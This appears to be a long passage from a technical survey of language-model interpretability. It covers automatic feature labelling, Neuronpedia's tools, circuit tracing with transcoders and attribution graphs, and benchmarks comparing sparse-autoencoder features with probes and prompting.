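Bad labels also affect research that treats them as correct answers. The 2025 paper *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* compared a model's direct descriptions of features with automatic labels. A manual check of 100 descriptions that had scored zero attributed 43.5% of the failures to poor automatic labels and 27% to clear mistakes by the model. In some cases the model's description was better than the label. The check covered only failed descriptions, so it doesn't show how many labels are bad overall.

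One cause of bad labels is that the language model is often given only the examples that activate the feature most strongly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds weaker ones, using up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the feature's range of strengths. Two different language models write the labels and test each other's on separate texts. A label that fits only the strongest examples should do badly in this test.

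Labels that are too broad are harder to catch. Suppose a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't", and its label is "the word 'stop'". The label fits every activating passage, and few random passages contain "stop", so the label can score almost 1. Passages with "stop" after other words would expose the mistake, but *Open Source Automated Interpretability* warns that random counterexamples reveal little about it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests labels on passages closer to these, in which the feature is inactive but a feature with a similar direction is active. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates labels from a feature's internal representation and uses a filter that marks down vague umbrella terms such as "things" or "important words".

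Accurate labels can still mislead when two features split a concept. One researcher in Kim and colleagues' study found a feature active on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another active only on "state". The first feature seemed to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state". Each label looked right on its own page, and the researcher noticed the gap only by comparing the two features. This is the same problem as the missing "snake" in feature absorption, and a better label for either feature would not fix it.

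Some labels are bad because of the dictionary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares stable features, which reappear when the dictionary is retrained, with unstable ones, which don't. Stable features have noticeably higher detection scores. Among labels that scored above 0.7, 38.9% of those for unstable features mention a substring, compared with 11.3% of those for stable features. Labels for stable features more often describe how words work in a phrase.

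A correct label for what activates a feature may also reveal little about how the feature affects the output. In a Gemma 2 2B transcoder, Neuronpedia labels one feature "explains", but the feature directly lowers the logit of that word. Someone who steers with it to get more explanations may get fewer, although the feature is at layer 0, so later layers could reverse the effect. To handle such cases, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al., 2025) also scores features by how the output changes when someone changes their strength. It reports that this explains some features that other methods miss.

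### Search, the programming interface and the open-source release

One way to find a feature on Neuronpedia without knowing its number is to search the labels by meaning. A query for "sadness", for example, can find a feature labelled "grief". The results depend entirely on the labels, so a search for "deception" may miss a suitable feature that has a bad label. If the search does find a feature, the user still has to test it.

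The other way is to enter a text and see which features are most active on it. This works even for features with no label. A related tool lists the strongest features on each token and can hide those that are active too often. In one Gemma Scope view, Neuronpedia sets the limit at a density of 0.75%, which would exclude feature 12869. A separate switch hides the special token at the start of the text.

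Programs can use the same functions through an API, open since March 2024, which Neuronpedia says was the first of its kind. A researcher can send a prompt, and the site's servers run the model and return feature strengths or steered text. By June 2025 the API was handling up to 100,000 requests a day. Each user has a limit, which Lin raises for free when a research project needs more. For large studies, downloading the data in bulk is better than requesting features one at a time.

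On 31 March 2025 Lin published the site's code and all its public data. The data took up more than 4 terabytes and covered 11 models, with over 60 million features, over 50 million labels and over 3 billion stored activations, or about 50 activations per feature. Neuronpedia has grown considerably since then and has dashboards for more than 64 million features from Gemma Scope 2 alone.

Anyone can now run a private copy of the site with their own model and dictionaries, or reuse only parts of it, such as the web pages or the server that runs the models. Lin had found that each collaboration with a research group took up his team's engineering time, and he hoped researchers would add the functions they needed themselves. But he warned that the code was not yet well documented, and expected his team to do most of this work in the near term. Label search in a private copy requires an OpenAI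 API key, according to Neuronpedia.

### Tools that need no sparse dictionary

During 2026 the site added several methods that don't use sparse autoencoders. In May it introduced natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic had developed. The method uses two trained language models instead of a dictionary. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes the aim as training Claude to explain its own activations.

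Neuronpedia began with pairs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, each for a single layer. By default, API users can have about 1,900 tokens explained per hour. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, warn that the verbalizer can make things up. They also gave it the directions of dictionary features and got "passable explanations" for some of them, but they called the experiment unscientific and could not say why it sometimes worked. If this method becomes reliable, it would avoid the choice of examples and prompts that causes many of the problems with automatic labels.

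The Jacobian lens, which the site added in July, turns an activation into a ranked list of words. Dashboards use W_U alone to find a feature's favoured tokens, which ignores later layers. The lens adds a matrix J for each layer that estimates their average effect. With h as the activation, *jspace-lenses* gives the formula as:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. J is the average rate at which the final residual stream changes when h changes, measured here over 1,000 prompts. The lens therefore requires one fitted matrix per layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, each matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, a sixteenth as many as the weights of a 32K dictionary.

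In an example from *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), a Qwen model answers a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens ranks "spiders" first, although the word is not in the question. The lens's developers at Anthropic argue that such words belong to a shared workspace inside the model. *J-Lens*, however, reports a failed replication on GPT-2. To check the code, its author replaced J with the identity matrix. This should give exactly the same results as the logit lens, an older method without J, and it did.

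Neuronpedia now also has pages for more than 36,000 attention heads across 37 models. HeadVis, another tool from Anthropic, runs a model on text and records which earlier tokens each head attends to, so it needs only the model and a text collection. Users can sort heads by precomputed scores, as Lin and Chanin (2026) explain in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*. One score measures how strongly a head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, which can help the model continue a repeated name. The first version misnumbered the layers of some Qwen models because only every fourth layer in those models has full attention. Lin and Chanin corrected this a month later.

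All of these tools need to read and change activations quickly in many different models. Lin built interp-engine for this and released it in August 2026. It extends vLLM, a program for running language models at high speed, and gives 34 hook points the same names in every supported model. It needs only the model's weights and suitable hardware. In his own tests, reported in *Introducing: interp-engine* (2026), Lin measured more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face Transformers on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large open model, but about 7 times the speed in a demonstration of the Jacobian lens. He also compared the outputs for more than 50 models with those of other tools, and found errors in some of those tools.

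In November 2026 Neuronpedia returned to neurons, the subject it had started with. Its *GPT2-Small* page lists a new release of MLP neurons alongside ICA Lens, which also doesn't use a sparse autoencoder. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, and their pages need activating texts but no dictionary, because the neurons are already part of the model. Researchers had largely turned away from neurons, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and used them to trace circuits.

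## Tracing circuits through dictionary features

If a user gives Gemma 2 2B the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and lists the active features at every layer, the list may include features for Texas, capital cities and Austin. It doesn't show whether the model got from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or directly from Dallas to Austin because the two names often occur together. In the second case, the Texas feature could be active without affecting the answer. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer* that many active features don't affect the output, and that those that do are often spread over many layers.

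Ablating the Texas feature would show whether it affects the model's output, but not what activated it or which later features it acts through. To find that out, researchers returned to circuits, building them from dictionary features instead of the attention heads that Wang and colleagues had used.

### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from sparse autoencoder features. They weighted each feature by how much ablating it changes the model's performance, and each connection by the direct effect of one feature on another. Measuring these effects by ablation takes one model run per active feature. With 80 active features per token in each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, a ten-token prompt would need more than 20,000 runs.

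Gradients give an estimate for all the features at once. If m is the score of interest, such as a logit difference, the simplest version is:

effect of ablating feature i ≈ −fᵢ × ∂m/∂fᵢ

The derivative measures how m responds to a tiny change in the feature's strength. The formula assumes that m keeps responding at the same rate as that strength falls to zero, which is often wrong in a nonlinear network. Hanna and colleagues describe such estimates as faster than ablation but lower in quality.

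Marks and colleagues also used their circuits to make a classifier generalise better. In their method, called SHIFT, a person looks through the features behind the classifier's decisions and ablates those irrelevant to the task. This would be hard to do with attention heads, because a single head usually does several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder describes what the residual stream contains at one point, but the model's next step runs through thousands of neurons. How much one feature affects another therefore depends on everything else that is active, which is a drawback for tracing circuits.

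### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder, but a different target. It reads the input x of an MLP layer and learns to produce that layer's output. The loss, which *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) also uses for a model of cell biology, is:

Loss = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Here x̂ is the transcoder's output. A researcher with a transcoder for every layer can replace the model's neurons with features. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used this replacement to trace circuits backwards from a chosen feature. Their program extends every path by one step, keeps only the most important paths, and finally merges them into a graph.

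The advantage is that the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product. When feature s is active with strength fₛ, it adds fₛdₛ to the residual stream, where dₛ is its direction. A later feature t reads along its encoder direction eₜ, so s adds fₛ(dₛ · eₜ) to the sum that determines whether t is active. If a Texas feature has strength 10 and dₛ · eₜ is 0.3, it adds 3. At strength 20 it adds 6, whatever else is active. With neurons in between, doubling the strength could have switched some of them on and left others off, so the effect might have grown by any amount.

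Two nonlinear parts remain. Attention heads compare activations to decide how strongly to attend to each token, and normalisation divides each activation by its size. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, record both while the model runs on the prompt and then hold them fixed. A head that puts 60% of its attention on "Dallas" now multiplies whatever it reads there by 0.6 and by a fixed matrix, which is a linear operation. Every direct route between two features is then linear too, and the sum that feature t receives splits exactly into contributions from earlier parts of the graph:

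hₜ = Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the strength of source s, and wₛₜ adds up all the routes from s to t that don't pass through another feature. The split applies to the sum before the activation function. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, points out that the split therefore works even for a feature that stayed inactive.

### Features that write to several layers

Models often repeat the same computation across several layers. In many models, the residual stream grows through the network, so information has to be amplified to remain noticeable. Separate transcoders for each layer learn a new feature for each repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features.

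Crosscoders avoid such repetition by learning one set of features for several layers together. The variant that Ameisen and colleagues use is the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of the output at layer ℓ adds up what the features from all layers so far contribute:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} a_k

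The loss adds the squared errors for all layers to a smooth sparsity penalty like the tanh one in SAELens. With this design, the seven Copenhagen steps collapsed into features at layer 1. The graph is easier to read but may be less accurate. The per-layer graph had shown Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn, and if the model works that way, the shorter graph omits this.

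Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of memory and compute to train. A feature in the first of 26 layers needs 26 decoder directions, and the average feature needs 13.5. For Gemma 2 2B, 2 million features would have about 67 billion weights, 25 times as many as the model itself. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training them on 1 billion tokens would take 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics card. Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders only for its two smallest models.

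Skip transcoders add a linear term, W_skip x, with no sparsity penalty, to an ordinary transcoder. They seemed to need less compute than cross-layer transcoders. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind compared the designs in a review of circuit tracing. Skip transcoders reconstructed GPT-2's MLP outputs better than ordinary ones but didn't produce better graphs, perhaps because the linear term also passes on errors from earlier layers. They helped somewhat on Llama 3.2 1B. Cross-layer transcoders generally did best on both models, even when the designs had similar numbers of parameters, though per-layer ones weren't dramatically worse.

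### The Dallas graph in circuit-tracer

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, circuit-tracer, on 29 May. Before then, only one library could find circuits in dictionaries, although several could train them. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote circuit-tracer as Anthropic Fellows, and Decode built it into Neuronpedia, where anyone can type a prompt and get a graph without writing code. Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs there by mid-June, according to Lin.

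The user names a language model and a set of transcoders. The library replaces each MLP layer with its transcoder and adds back the error term, so on this prompt the altered model produces exactly the same output as the original. The error terms are constants and appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs.

Attribution starts from the most likely next tokens, taking enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. One backward pass per target gives the direct contribution of every earlier feature, error node and input token. The library then repeats this with the features as targets. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limited attribution to the 7,500 most influential features to save memory. Computing a graph took seconds for the smallest Qwen3 model and a minute or two for the one with 14 billion parameters.

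The resulting graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt, so the library prunes it. For each node, it converts the incoming contributions into shares of their total absolute size, then multiplies the shares along each path. If a "say Austin" feature supplies half the input of the "Austin" logit, and a Texas feature supplies 40% of the input of "say Austin", this path has a strength of 0.2. With the shares in a matrix A, the sum over paths of every length is:

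B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, the algorithm keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then prunes the connections in a similar way. For an acronym prompt in Ameisen and colleagues' paper, this left 55 nodes, while a 95% threshold would have left 236.

The next step is manual. The user reads the dashboards of the remaining features, labels them, and groups those that do the same job on this prompt into supernodes. In the Dallas graph that Hanna and colleagues share on Neuronpedia, they kept 22 features and put 19 of them into five groups:

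| Supernode | Features | Where they are active |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 5, layers 1 to 15 | "capital" |
| State | 2, layers 0 and 6 | "state" |
| Texas | 6, layers 4 to 20 | "Dallas" |
| Say a capital city | 4, layers 7 to 21 | "is" |
| Preposition before a place name | 2, layers 18 and 19 | "is" |

One of the features for saying a capital city is the one Neuronpedia relabelled "cities" using its newer prompt. Someone who trusted the old label could have left the feature out of the circuit.

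In the graph, "Dallas" activates the Texas features, which raise the score of "Austin". According to the joint review, other paths go directly from Dallas to Austin. So the model seems to use both strategies, which the list of active features could not tell apart.

### Testing the graph

The graph describes the altered model, and the original may work differently. Hanna and colleagues therefore tested whether the Texas features determine which capital Gemma 2 2B names. They traced a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found California features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original strength, in layers 16 to 21. The test used cross-layer transcoders with 2.5 million features.

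The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento", the capital of California, rose from outside the top five answers to 30%. The rise is stronger evidence than the fall, because almost any large disturbance could make the right answer less probable, but few would make "Sacramento" more probable. In Hanna and colleagues' chart of these results, the prompt has a slightly different wording, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in".

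Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, had done the same swap on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model, and also got "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals.

One weakness is that Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their strength before the output changed much. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. If the Texas features made up the model's entire Texas step, for example, setting them to zero should be enough to change the output.

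Some of the other confirmations are also nearly guaranteed. With attention fixed, suppressing a feature almost has to change the next feature as the graph predicts, because the prediction and the experiment use the same weights. The informative results are those further along the path, especially changes in the model's output.

### How much the graphs capture

Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model by running the model without error terms. This version chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of a varied set of prompts. They picked prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so easy tokens didn't inflate the result.

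For graphs, which include error nodes, they use two other scores. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from something other than error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is stricter, because it follows the influence on the output back to where it starts and counts only the share that begins in the prompt. On one prompt about telephone interviews the scores were:

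| | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

With per-layer transcoders, 63% of the influence on the output came from error nodes, although only 22% of the typical node's input did, because errors accumulate along a path. If a fifth of each node's input is error, 64% of the influence can be traced back over two steps (0.8²) but only 41% over four (0.8⁴). Shorter paths account for a large part of the advantage of cross-layer transcoders.

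Imitating the model's output more closely doesn't necessarily raise the replacement score. For the joint review, researchers fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 skip transcoders to bring the altered model's predictions closer to the original's. The match clearly improved, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

A high score also doesn't prove that the features work the way the model does. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The graphs predicted these effects fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. When they disturbed the original and the altered model in the same way, the two models' responses were similar one layer later but diverged quickly over the following layers.

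Error nodes can make a graph useless. When someone asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled capitals and spelling, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. The graph also omits inactive features, even if their inactivity explains the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are success cases. A user who types an arbitrary prompt into Neuronpedia, with a smaller model and usually weaker transcoders, probably won't do better.

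Each graph also covers a single prompt. Haiku completed twelve prompts with the word "during", but Ameisen and colleagues found no feature that was active on all twelve. Lindsey and colleagues, in the joint review, compare the graphs to execution traces because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. Other researchers had found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. The graphs show no sign of this and instead contain many separate features for particular combinations of digits.

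### Attention

Fixing the attention patterns makes the calculation exact, but the graph then doesn't show why heads attend where they do, which a researcher may want to explain. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally", but it doesn't show the key step, that a head attended to "Sally" because that word had followed "Aunt" before. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph for the answer "B" likewise doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

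The same limitation would affect the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. It consists entirely of attention heads, many of which direct where other heads attend. A standard attribution graph for the Mary and John sentence would take that attention as given, but it would cover the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left out.

Attention is harder to explain because a head's score for a token depends on two activations, one at the attending token and one at the token it may attend to. If each activation contains 100 active features, the score splits into 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features, and every head has its own set.

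The research group OpenMOSS extended circuit tracing by replacing the attention layers too, using a sparse dictionary called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). Lin and colleagues reported that Neuronpedia added these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in April 2026. For each attention feature, the page lists the individual features and pairs of features that made it attend from one token to another. The Dallas graph is also available in this form. For other models, the site's graphs still treat attention as fixed.

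### Replications and other models

Groups outside Anthropic have reproduced many of the original findings. Goodfire traced how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some features suppressed lower numbers only when the starting year was close to 11, and others favoured large numbers whatever the year. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. An earlier hand analysis of this behaviour differed somewhat, and the joint review attributes the difference mainly to sparse training favouring features for narrow cases.

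The review also contradicts Ameisen and colleagues, who found that transcoders trained on unshuffled activations were significantly worse. In the replications, using unshuffled activations made training less stable but made almost no difference to the final result. If that holds, people without much storage can worry less about buffer size.

In 2026 researchers applied the method to more kinds of models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* covers Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, *DifFRACT* covers diffusion models, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* uses newly trained transcoders to study how Gemma 3 4B processes images. The need for transcoders is still the main obstacle to studying a new model. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders.

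### Models with fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained the language model itself with most of its weights at zero, so each neuron has few connections and a reader can follow them without a dictionary. Neuronpedia has a viewer for one such model, trained only on Python code, though Lin and colleagues warn that it isn't fully validated.

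Its neurons still need interpretation. One neuron is strongly positive on the keyword "for" and strongly negative on the function name "sorted", so Neuronpedia labels the two directions separately. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim are studying the model's individual weights. They set one weight to zero, measure how much the predictions change on many texts, and try to work out when the weight matters. They would count a weight as understood if they could write a short program that predicts when it matters.

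A sparse model trained from scratch doesn't directly explain an existing one such as Gemma, Qwen or Claude, but OpenAI's researchers report preliminary results suggesting they could adapt the method to do so. Researchers who study the sparse model for its own sake don't have to ask whether a replacement works the same way as the original, because there is no replacement.

### The work left for people

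Wang and colleagues needed templates, paired prompts and a new round of patching for each class of heads. With circuit-tracer, one prompt is enough to get candidate parts and connections within minutes. The software needs no hypothesis, so it can find a step that nobody thought to test for.

The remaining work is mostly interpretation. A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Automatic labels help the user start, but Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable. They also tried to form the supernodes automatically, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce this work, but in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, published a few months later, human experts still derived the final circuits. The user also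 has to design the interventions, which in the Dallas example meant tracing a second prompt and choosing the layers and strengths.

The Dallas graph takes less work partly because it explains only one answer to one sentence, whereas Wang and colleagues tested their circuit on many prompts. To show that Gemma 2 2B generally names capitals in two steps, a researcher would have to trace prompts about many cities, match up features that differ from graph to graph, and test the result on new prompts. Hanna and colleagues say it is still unknown how to combine several circuits into one account of a task.

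## Dictionary features compared with simpler methods

The quality of a circuit built from dictionary features depends on the quality of those features. Researchers have compared the features with simpler methods on practical tasks, such as detecting a concept in a text or steering a model towards a topic. The simpler methods include probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations, and instructions in the prompt. In the main comparisons of 2025, the simpler methods usually performed better.

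### What SAEBench measures

People who design sparse autoencoders usually judge them by two things, sparsity (L0) and how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could do perfectly on both. With a separate feature for every possible activation, it would have an L0 of 1 and no error term, and it would explain nothing. Their benchmark, SAEBench, therefore adds tests of what people want to do with features:

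| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well when it runs on the reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a feature's label to tell which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether one feature, or a few, can separate texts with a concept from texts without it |
| Absorption | Whether a feature for a word's first letter misses some words it should cover |
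| RAVEL | Whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan but keep French as its language |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes dangerous knowledge of biology and leaves other knowledge intact |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether ablating a few features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether ablating the features for one concept spares the probes for other concepts |

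The team trained more than 200 dictionaries on the same data in the same order. The dictionaries covered seven designs, with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 and L0 from 20 to 1,000. Most of the reported results come from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

Good reconstruction at a given L0 was a poor predictor of the other scores. Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed activations worse than TopK and BatchTopK ones, but did best on five of the eight tests when L0 was between 40 and 200. The old ReLU design had the worst reconstruction, but its widest dictionaries were the best at single-feature probing when L0 was above 200.

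Wider dictionaries preserved the model's predictions better and had features that were easier to label. But in most designs absorption got worse, and ablating a few features became less effective at removing an unwanted cue. Choosing the widest dictionary for its better reconstruction may therefore make it harder to isolate a concept. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, since sparser dictionaries are often easier to read and denser ones do better on reconstruction and RAVEL.

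Some of these rankings may not carry over to other models. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, Matryoshka dictionaries lost their advantage in removing spurious correlations. The team suspects that a model this small represents professions and demographics only weakly, in which case the test measures the model as much as the dictionary. Sparse probing scores were also close together, so they did little to distinguish the designs.

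SAEBench mainly compares dictionaries with one another. Its probing test includes a simple baseline, a probe that uses single coordinates of the residual stream. Every dictionary clearly beat the baseline's score of 0.65. But Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods outperform sparse autoencoders on several of their tasks. They kept those tasks to cover a wide range of uses.

### A test with known answers

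A low score on a real model is hard to diagnose. The dictionary may have failed, or the model may not represent the concept in the way the test assumes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, removed the second possibility by generating activations from features they had chosen themselves:

a = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b

Each dᵢ is a known direction, cᵢ is its strength and b is a fixed offset. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Two thirds of the features form hierarchies in which, for example, a "dog" feature could be active only when "animal" is, and never together with "bird". Every activation is a sum of a few directions, so the data satisfy the assumption that sparse autoencoders make.

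They trained dictionaries of 4,096 features and matched each learned feature to the closest true one. They then scored it as a detector, using precision P, the share of its activations that are correct, and recall R, the share of the true feature's occurrences that it catches:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88, while logistic-regression probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.974. The probes were trained with labels, which sparse autoencoders don't use, and covered only the 4,096 most frequent features. Still, the dictionaries recover the true features imperfectly even when those features are ordinary directions. Raising L0 improved recall but lowered precision, so changing the sparsity did not solve the problem.

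Matching pursuit dictionaries explained the most variance in this test but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, these dictionaries explained even more variance while their F1 fell. The slower encoder seems to use accidental overlaps between directions to help rebuild the activation without finding the features that produced it.

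*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar gap on the same benchmark. A TopK dictionary with 20 active features explained 89.7% of the variance, and a BatchTopK one with 100 explained 89.1%. The average similarity between true and learned directions was 0.64 for the first and 0.49 for the second. Matryoshka had the lowest similarity of the four designs tested, although it did best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's study. The two studies used different settings and ways of matching directions, so it remains unclear which design is best. Both indicate that variance explained is a weak guide to whether a dictionary has found the right features.

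Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept that a dictionary with 4,096 entries for 16,384 features has to mix some of them, but they regard this as the problem to solve, because dictionaries for real models are probably too narrow as well. A larger uncertainty is that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated. Still, the result weakens a common defense of sparse autoencoders, that they do badly on language models only because the models don't store concepts as directions.

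### AxBench: detecting and steering

Researchers at Stanford designed *AxBench* to compare dictionaries directly with prompting, fine-tuning and simple supervised methods. They took 500 of Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features at each of four layers, two in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and two in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts containing the concept that each label described. The supervised methods could learn from 144 examples per concept, half of which contained it.

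The detection test includes some deliberately misleading texts. If the concept is river banks, such a text might mention a bank that lends money. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering test, the model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. A language model rates the concept, the instruction-following and the fluency from 0 to 2, and the benchmark combines the three with a harmonic mean:

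Score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. A method therefore gets no credit for forcing the concept into an answer that ignores the question. The averages over the four sites were:

| Method | Needs examples of the concept | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | no | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | yes | not tested | 0.615 |
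| ReFT-r1, introduced with AxBench | yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Dictionary feature, found by its label | no | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen using the examples | yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | yes | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means is a simple method that averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the labelled dictionary features at both tasks. The dictionaries for the 2B model were trained on its base version rather than the chat version. This mismatch doesn't explain the result, because the features were worse at detection on the 9B model, for which Gemma Scope has chat dictionaries at the two layers tested.

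The rise from 0.695 to 0.917 shows that the dictionary often contained a much better feature than the one chosen by its label. The AxBench team accepts that automatic labels explain part of the poor result. However, 0.917 is hardly better than the score from counting words. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote most of the others, so differences in vocabulary may have made many of the texts easy to classify.

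Choosing a better detector didn't improve steering. Probes were among the best detectors but steered even worse than dictionary features. A direction can separate texts well because it correlates with the concept, yet still have little effect when added to the activations.

### The 2026 reply

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the low steering scores are due more to how AxBench picked and labelled features than to the dictionaries. They replaced labels written by a language model with tags that people had given their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics.

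Their program measures the share of each post's tokens on which a feature is active. If the share exceeds a threshold, the feature "predicts" the tag, and the program compares the predictions with the real tags using a modified F1. False positives carry a weight of

w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

where π is the share of posts with the tag. With their π₀ of 0.001 and a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10, so a false alarm costs ten times as much as a miss. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, dropped features with little direct effect on the output, and took the 50 best pairs of feature and tag from each forum.

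With these pairs, dictionary features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as the LoRA reference on several forums. The reference is AxBench's LoRA score for the 9B model, roughly 0.6. Dictionary features had scored between 0.14 and 0.19 on the same benchmark. Prompting still did better. The answers are often odd even when they score well. With an "alcohol" feature switched on, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised drinking responsibly, which earned 1.5. With a "China" feature, it answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which scored zero because it ignored the question.

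The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, they got scores much like those in AxBench. AxBench's results therefore show roughly how well a random feature with an automatic label performs, while the reply's results are for the best-matched features. The selection kept at most 550 features per layer, about 0.4% of a dictionary of 131,000. The selected features steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia labels, so the selection matters as well as the new labels.

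The comparison with LoRA is also uneven. Tags such as "baseball" are simpler than many automatic labels, and prompting scored higher with them too. LoRA's score comes from the harder AxBench concepts and might also rise if someone trained LoRA on the tags.

Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench applied one steering strength to every feature, but AxBench describes choosing the strength separately for each concept. This is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. They did use different layers and much sparser dictionaries than AxBench, and they clamped features, whereas AxBench added the feature's direction. Denser dictionaries changed their scores little. They could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with Llama Scope, so the method may depend on the model or its dictionaries.

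They see modest practical use for steering with features, which they describe as "controlled damage" to the model. They think its main value is in research, where it can confirm what a feature does.

### Probes, and a change of course at DeepMind

Probes are commonly used to detect concepts. If a dictionary's features already correspond to concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should need fewer examples and be more robust. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* under the conditions where dictionaries should help most: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test texts that differ from the training texts.

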